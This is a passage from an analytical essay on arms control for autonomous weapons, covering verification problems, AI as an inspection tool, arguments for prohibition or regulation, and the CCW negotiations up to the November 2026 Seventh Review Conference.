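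Schörnig and Sauer consider it futile to count autonomous weapons, so they call for qualitative arms control, which concerns what weapons can do and how armies use them. They argue that an international legal instrument should address specific uses and who or what makes the decisions in each, so that people remain legally accountable and morally responsible for deadly force.

This fits the two munitions better than any limit on hardware. A rule could require human approval for attacks in a town, whatever the weapon looks like, and it would still apply after every software update. It also matches the distinction between control by design and control in use. Schörnig and Sauer make the law clearer by setting out what the rule should require, but they give no procedure for checking whether an army obeys it. An inspector who cannot see the approval step in the software can see even less of how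 a crew behaves during an operation.

### Artificial intelligence as an inspection tool

AI can also help inspectors to check other agreements, on nuclear weapons or landmines for example. The idea is old. A 1987 volume from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute already had a chapter on it, as Schörnig and Sauer recall. By 2019 Lueck could report a number of experiments:

- Researchers wrote a program to tell uranium mills from copper mills on satellite images, where the two look very similar. It followed a decision tree that people had drawn up in advance, so it did not learn by itself.
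- A team at University College London trained a system to recognise weapons in x-ray images of sealed freight containers.
- Several groups combined ground-penetrating radar with machine learning to distinguish anti-personnel mines from harmless objects such as drinks cans.
- The Bochum Verification Project used microphones and ground sensors to identify types of military vehicle, and was right in 69 to 98 per cent of cases. Lueck thought machine learning could make the results more consistent.
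- Four groups tested machine learning on data from the worldwide stations that listen for nuclear explosions. Their prototypes made the automatic evaluation more accurate, but the researchers did not consider them ready for operation.

Most of these were prototypes, and Lueck found no evidence that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was using machine learning to analyse satellite images. But confidence in AI was growing inside the agency. Schörnig and Sauer cite an internal poll, published in 2020, in which 86 per cent of respondents were very or somewhat confident that AI could help with safeguards surveillance.

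All the systems on Lueck's list analyse something physical, such as the shape of a building or the noise of an engine, so none could find the approval step in a loitering munition. Lueck calls AI both part of the problem and part of the solution, but it is a solution mostly for other weapons. Lueck hoped that arms control could use AI to build capacity before AI-controlled weapons arrived, since inspectors' data was already digital while a weapon had to cope with the unpredictable real world. But the weapons arrived first. Reinhold reports that both sides in Ukraine use drones with autonomous navigation and, in some cases, rudimentary target identification.

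The *CNTR Monitor 2025*, the yearbook of the arms control cluster, covered the subject again in November 2025, with Reinhold and Schörnig among its authors. When announcing it, PRIF (2025) mentioned using AI to verify ceasefire agreements, which was not among Lueck's examples, and expected AI to make verification more effective by evaluating large amounts of data. Malte Göttsche, one of the editors, said the volume concentrated on technology already in use or about to be. PEASEC lists the opportunities and challenges of AI in verification as one of the volume's three main themes.

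One of those challenges is whether states will accept the software's findings. Schörnig and Sauer note that the results depend heavily on the training data, and that a government accused of a breach may reject findings from an opaque algorithm. They report that most commentators therefore want AI to assist human inspectors, not replace them. They think new technology is unlikely to make up for a lack of trust between the relevant states.

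An American proposal faces the same difficulty. At the UN General Assembly in September 2025, President Trump announced that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with an AI verification system "that everyone can trust". Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* argues that such a system could help the convention's members collect and compare information, but could not create a verification regime they have never agreed on.

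### Whether a treaty without verification is worthless

A sceptical government may ask why it should sign a treaty on autonomous weapons if nobody can verify compliance, since honest states would give up an advantage that dishonest ones kept. Lueck observes that states still have a basic mistrust of each other after agreeing to limit arms, and that verification reduces it. Schörnig expected in 2016 that the support of militarily advanced states would depend on solving the verification problem.

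Neither Lueck nor Schörnig and Sauer answer the objection directly. Lueck turns to openness and confidence-building instead of verification, but does not show that a treaty could do without verification. Schörnig and Sauer come closer, because a rule on who decides has a purpose even where no inspector can enforce it. It makes clear who is responsible for an attack, and a court or a military superior can hold them accountable.

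History provides some support for a treaty without strong verification. AMC Insights (2026), a publication from Uppsala University, scored arms control treaties by the intensity of their verification. START I, the US–Soviet treaty on strategic nuclear weapons, scored 58.69, the Biological Weapons Convention 18.82, and the treaty that bans nuclear weapons from the seabed 13.82. The analysis attributes the low scores more to the politics of the negotiations than to how dangerous the weapons are. Governments have therefore concluded treaties on very dangerous weapons without being able to check compliance properly. However, the Soviet Union violated the Biological Weapons Convention by running a large secret weapons programme after it had joined.

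The strength of the objection depends on the treaty's purpose. If the treaty is meant to protect civilians, much of its effect can come from within each member state, through training, military discipline and the national laws Hoffberger-Pippan and Vohs propose against companies. A state that keeps a person in charge of attacks on a town protects the people there even if its rival does not do the same. The objection is stronger if the treaty is meant to prevent an arms race in speed. A navy that suspects its opponent has removed the delay caused by a human operator has a strong reason to do the same, and a promise that nobody can check will not reassure it.

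## Prohibition, regulation and the UN talks, 2019 to November 2026

A treaty to protect civilians would need different rules from one to slow an arms race, so the reasons for new law affect what it should contain. Schörnig and Sauer give three reasons, concerning the law, human dignity and the risk of escalation.

### The case for new law

International humanitarian law requires attackers to distinguish combatants from civilians and to call off an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive. In December 2025 Schörnig and Sauer wrote that no machine could yet do this reliably, and that few if any technical specialists disagreed. Whether a man with a rifle is a soldier or a farmer guarding sheep depends on context and social meaning, which people misread too. Schörnig and Sauer added that deep neural networks, the usual technology for recognising images, are easy to mislead, citing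 a 2022 chapter by Sauer.

Both claims may soon be out of date, since AI has improved a great deal since 2022. Reinhold's article of March 2026 still described target identification on drones in Ukraine as rudimentary, which fits Schörnig and Sauer's view. But software will probably be able to identify a tank well before it can weigh civilian harm against military advantage, a judgment on which experienced officers disagree. The evidence that software cannot yet do these things is stronger than the evidence that it never will.

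Even a good system will sometimes fail because of a software fault, the confusion of battle or an enemy's deception. If such a failure kills civilians, Schörnig and Sauer fear a "responsibility gap". A commander who had no reason to expect the error may not be guilty of a war crime, the programmer may have finished the work years earlier, and a court cannot try the weapon. Better technology would make such cases rarer, but it would not settle who is responsible for them.

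Schörnig and Sauer also argue that under existing law, people are expected to make these decisions, so delegating them to machines requires new law. But if the law already obliges people to decide, a weapon that decides for them is already unlawful, and governments can say they only need to apply existing rules. A treaty would then serve to clarify the law, which would still be useful because states disagree about whether the obligation exists.

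The dignity argument applies however accurate the weapon is. Schörnig and Sauer draw on a 2019 *Global Policy* article, subtitled "Put Human Dignity First", by Rosert (who had left PRIF by then) and Sauer. On this view, a machine that selects people as targets reduces them to data points. It is not a moral agent and cannot recognise its victim as a fellow human being. Soldiers have dignity too, so this is wrong even if every victim is a lawful target. Schörnig and Sauer add that citizens of democracies already feel little of a war's political and financial burden, and may lose touch with humanitarian norms if nobody bears the moral burden of killing either.

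If engineers built a weapon that distinguished combatants from civilians better than any soldier and judged civilian harm as well as a good commander, the doubts about compliance would disappear. There might even be humanitarian reasons to prefer it to soldiers. The dignity argument would still apply, so it is an attractive basis for a treaty that should last for decades.

However, it has its own difficulties. A gunner who shells a trench from twenty kilometres away never sees the people in it, and it is not obvious that they die with more dignity than the victims of an algorithm. One answer is that a person decided to attack them and has to live with that decision. That would also explain much of the unease about landmines, which kill whoever steps on them. It is harder to explain why an algorithm may choose a tank with a crew inside as a target if it should not choose people.

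If two automated forces react to each other at machine speed, an incident could become a battle before anyone can intervene. Schörnig and Sauer call this the risk of "flash wars" and report that many countries see it as the biggest incentive for regulation. Better technology may increase the risk, because faster weapons leave people less time to intervene. Obeying humanitarian law would not prevent escalation, since two navies can escalate while attacking only warships. But the evidence for the risk is limited. Schörnig and Sauer's example is a simulated ship attack that General Goldfein presented in 2019. It shows how fast an automated attack can proceed, but it included a human decision and did not test how two automated forces would react to each other.

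### Two tiers, a general ban or existing law

Many participants in the Geneva talks favour a two-tier approach. As Schörnig and Sauer describe it, states would prohibit some uses of autonomy and limit the rest. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and numerous states want the prohibition to cover every weapon whose target profile, the description it compares with its sensor data, represents people. They would also prohibit weapons that nobody can control well enough to foresee their effects or prevent indiscriminate harm.

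Autonomous attacks on other targets, such as missiles or military vehicles, would remain lawful if users observed limits on time and place and if the weapon's design and use preserved meaningful human control. A drone that searches a town for men of fighting age would be illegal however accurate it was. The Phalanx gun would remain legal within suitable limits. A loitering munition that hunts armoured vehicles would also be legal in principle, but its use would require the human judgment that Schörnig and Sauer call for wherever people may be nearby.

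The approach addresses the three arguments unevenly. The ban on targeting people follows from the dignity argument, while the ban on uncontrollable weapons and many of the limits follow from the legal argument. The approach does least about escalation, because neither ban would cover two fleets whose guns and missiles fire automatically at each other's ships. Preventing escalation in that case would depend on how strict states made the limits.

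Governments that support two tiers can also mean different things by them. *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Hoffberger-Pippan, Vohs and Köhler, 2022), a paper for the German Institute for International and Security Affairs (SWP) in Berlin, describes a version that France presented in 2021 and Germany supported. It would prohibit only "fully autonomous" lethal weapons, which can change their own mission as well as select and attack targets. Weapons that stay within a framework set by their operators would count as partially autonomous and remain legal under conditions. The drone searching for men of fighting age could then be legal if an officer had fixed its mission and it complied with existing law. Hoffberger-Pippan, who worked at SWP before joining PRIF, and her co-authors suggested that Germany adopt this distinction, preferably include non-lethal weapons, and consider tighter restrictions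 in cities.

A general ban, Human Rights Watch's original demand, would end the dispute over which weapons belong in which tier and stop armies from deciding for themselves which limits were "appropriate". A ban would also deal with the tank crew and with automated fleets. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) warned that failure to act would leave civilians "dangerously exposed" to rapidly advancing technology. But the functional definition is so broad that supporters of a ban would have to exempt ship defences, and a ban with such exemptions would look much like the two-tier approach.

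The United States wants neither a ban nor a two-tier treaty. In a working paper of 4 November 2026, it argued that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. It preferred a non-binding text, which states could apply without waiting for ratification and revise as technology and military practice changed. It added that autonomy, properly used, can reduce the danger to civilians. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 summarised the working paper in *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026).

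The last point is fair, and the two-tier approach allows for it in missile defence. The argument about speed is less convincing, because the United States proposed to finish a first version only by the end of 2029, though a binding protocol would also take time to enter into force after its adoption. Existing law also has the advantage that the major military powers already accept it, but each government interprets it for itself, and it contains no explicit rule that a person must approve an attack in a town.

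### From near failure to an agreed text

The expert group nearly collapsed in 2022. At its March session, weeks after the invasion of Ukraine, Russia used the forum to justify the war, and many delegates left the room during its closing remarks. Russia called meaningful human control indispensable but opposed any new international law. Hoffberger-Pippan and colleagues thought it very likely that participants would declare the group a failure after its July meeting.

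The talks continued, though, and in 2023 the parties told the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). From 2024 the Dutch chair presented and revised a "rolling text" of such elements. In September 2025, Brazil said on behalf of 42 states that the text was a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later more than 70 states supported that view.

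In early September 2026 the group agreed on its text, and the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, announced the agreement by 128 countries, according to Arab News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). According to 日本時事新聞, the text defines these weapons as systems that can identify, select and engage targets without an operator's intervention and can cause death. It excludes cases in which the person planning or carrying out the attack decides on the specific target and the time. Under the text, states should keep the weapons under a responsible human chain of command, and responsibility cannot pass to the machine. States should also limit the types of target, the duration and the area, be able to deactivate the weapons where feasible, and guard against biased data and operators' tendency to trust a machine too readily.

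Schörnig and Sauer had written nine months earlier that positions in Geneva were converging, and the agreed text supports that claim. States had no common definition in 2016. In 2026 they accepted one based on what the weapon does, though it keeps the reference to lethality that Schörnig and Sauer consider misplaced. The text's limits on targets, time and place also resemble those the two researchers recommend.

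The convergence did not extend to prohibitions. The ICRC objected in a working paper that the group had only confirmed general principles of humanitarian law. It found two bans missing, one on autonomous weapons that target people and one on weapons whose behaviour users cannot predict. The ban on unpredictable weapons had wide support but was left out of the final text. States had thus agreed on much of the second tier, as a way of applying existing law, but left out the prohibitions in the first. The sentence on responsibility is similarly weak because it rules out blaming the machine but does not identify the person who must answer for a particular error.

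### Why agreement on substance was not enough

Schörnig and Sauer attribute the deadlock to a lack of political will, since autonomy is worth far more to armies than blinding lasers, landmines or cluster munitions were. Some people even compare it to gunpowder and nuclear weapons. Schörnig and Sauer say the difficulty lies with the five permanent members of the Security Council and other technologically advanced countries, such as Israel, Japan and Australia.

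This explains why some governments resist, but not fully why their resistance stops the others. The United States, Russia and China never joined the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines either, and other states concluded it without them. In the CCW, however, the consensus rule gives every opponent a veto. High military value and the consensus rule therefore both contribute to the deadlock, and proposals for breaking it mostly concern procedure.

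Two such proposals come from researchers working outside PRIF. In their SWP paper of 2022, Hoffberger-Pippan and colleagues advised Germany to prepare for talks elsewhere:

- NATO members could agree on common terms. To bring in the United States, the paper suggested the ICRC's compromise, "human control and judgement".
- The European Union could adopt a joint position and hope that others would follow its standards, as they had in cybersecurity.
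- The UN General Assembly could pass resolutions by majority. They would not bind anyone but could put political pressure on reluctant states.

The researchers conceded that regional organisations could not provide an inclusive solution and that no forum guaranteed success. They warned that China might not vote for a resolution unless Russia did, and thought regulation would be credible and lasting only if all the major powers supported the resolution.

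On 29 October 2026, the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, called on the CCW parties to begin negotiating an instrument. According to 日本時事新聞, 163 states voted in favour, nine abstained, and the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against. China abstained, much as the SWP paper had warned. The vote showed how isolated the opponents were, but three weeks later they could still block a negotiating mandate in Geneva.

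Rosert's proposal for majority voting would remove that veto in the CCW. IFSH's *New Policy Brief*, an announcement from her institute in Hamburg, presents it as a way to restore the convention's ability to make decisions. Her plan would keep the talks in the forum that the major military powers already attend, whereas they might not take part in a separate treaty process. But they might also leave the CCW if other countries began to outvote them, or stay out of the protocol. A protocol without them might still make autonomous attacks on people less respectable everywhere, though it would do little to prevent a flash war between countries that had not joined.

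### The Seventh Review Conference

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 under the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni. By the middle of the week, the Stop Killer Robots campaign counted 98 countries in favour of binding rules (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). If all of them are parties to the convention, they make up more than three quarters of its 128 members, above the two-thirds majority that Rosert has proposed. Russia, the United States and Israel opposed binding rules, according to *'Killer robots'* (2026), a Reuters report in The News International.

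The conference had several mandates for the expert group before it, which 日本時事新聞 compares with the final decision:

| Proposal or decision | Result the group should produce | Deadline | Meeting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Non-binding text | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | New protocol | Draft for the parties' 2027 meeting | 25 days in 2027 |
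| Another proposal in the conference papers | New protocol | Draft for the parties' 2028 meeting | 15 days a year |
| Decision | Instrument whose legal nature remains open | Report to the parties' 2028 meeting | 10 days a year |

The talks ended after four in the morning on 21 November. Thöni told AFP that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate", so the parties settled on "elaborate" (The New Indian Express, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026). Thöni expected the next two years to clarify which weapons states can forbid under humanitarian law and which they can regulate. This leaves the two-tier approach open, though the decision does not commit anyone to it.

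Reactions differed as sharply as they had in 2016. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, quoted the Swiss foreign ministry calling the mandate "a significant step forward" alongside a news report of a "minimal consensus". Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down", and the ICRC spoke of a missed opportunity. The mandate is a modest advance on that of 2023, since the group must now write an instrument rather than just its elements. But the parties kept the earlier formula about not prejudging the instrument's nature, so the main dispute has not changed since 2023.

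The outcome largely fits Schörnig and Sauer's diagnosis. States agreed on a definition and several practical limits when the conference endorsed the September text, but they could not agree to make such limits binding. Two of the most prominent opponents, the United States and Russia, are major military powers with much to gain from autonomy. Israel, which Schörnig and Sauer had named as a likely difficulty, also opposed binding rules.

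Some of the evidence fits less well. Japan and Australia, which they had also named, were not among the five states that voted against negotiations in October, and Belgium, a NATO member, wanted a protocol within a year. Military ambition alone does not determine a government's position. Russia also did more than protect a useful weapon. Reuters reported that its objections to the rules of procedure forced the cancellation of some formal meetings. The parties never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure for the conference and could not formally review how the convention was working. A party that obstructs the forum this way can hold up talks on any weapon, even one that its army values little.

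This also makes Rosert's reform less likely, because a conference that cannot adopt its usual rules is unlikely to agree on more controversial ones. Some observers and former military officials now want states to consider a process outside the CCW, like those used for landmines and cluster munitions. The expert group will meet again from 1 to 5 March 2027. Its 2028 report must recommend whether the parties should adopt the instrument as a binding protocol, and the group will decide on that recommendation by consensus.
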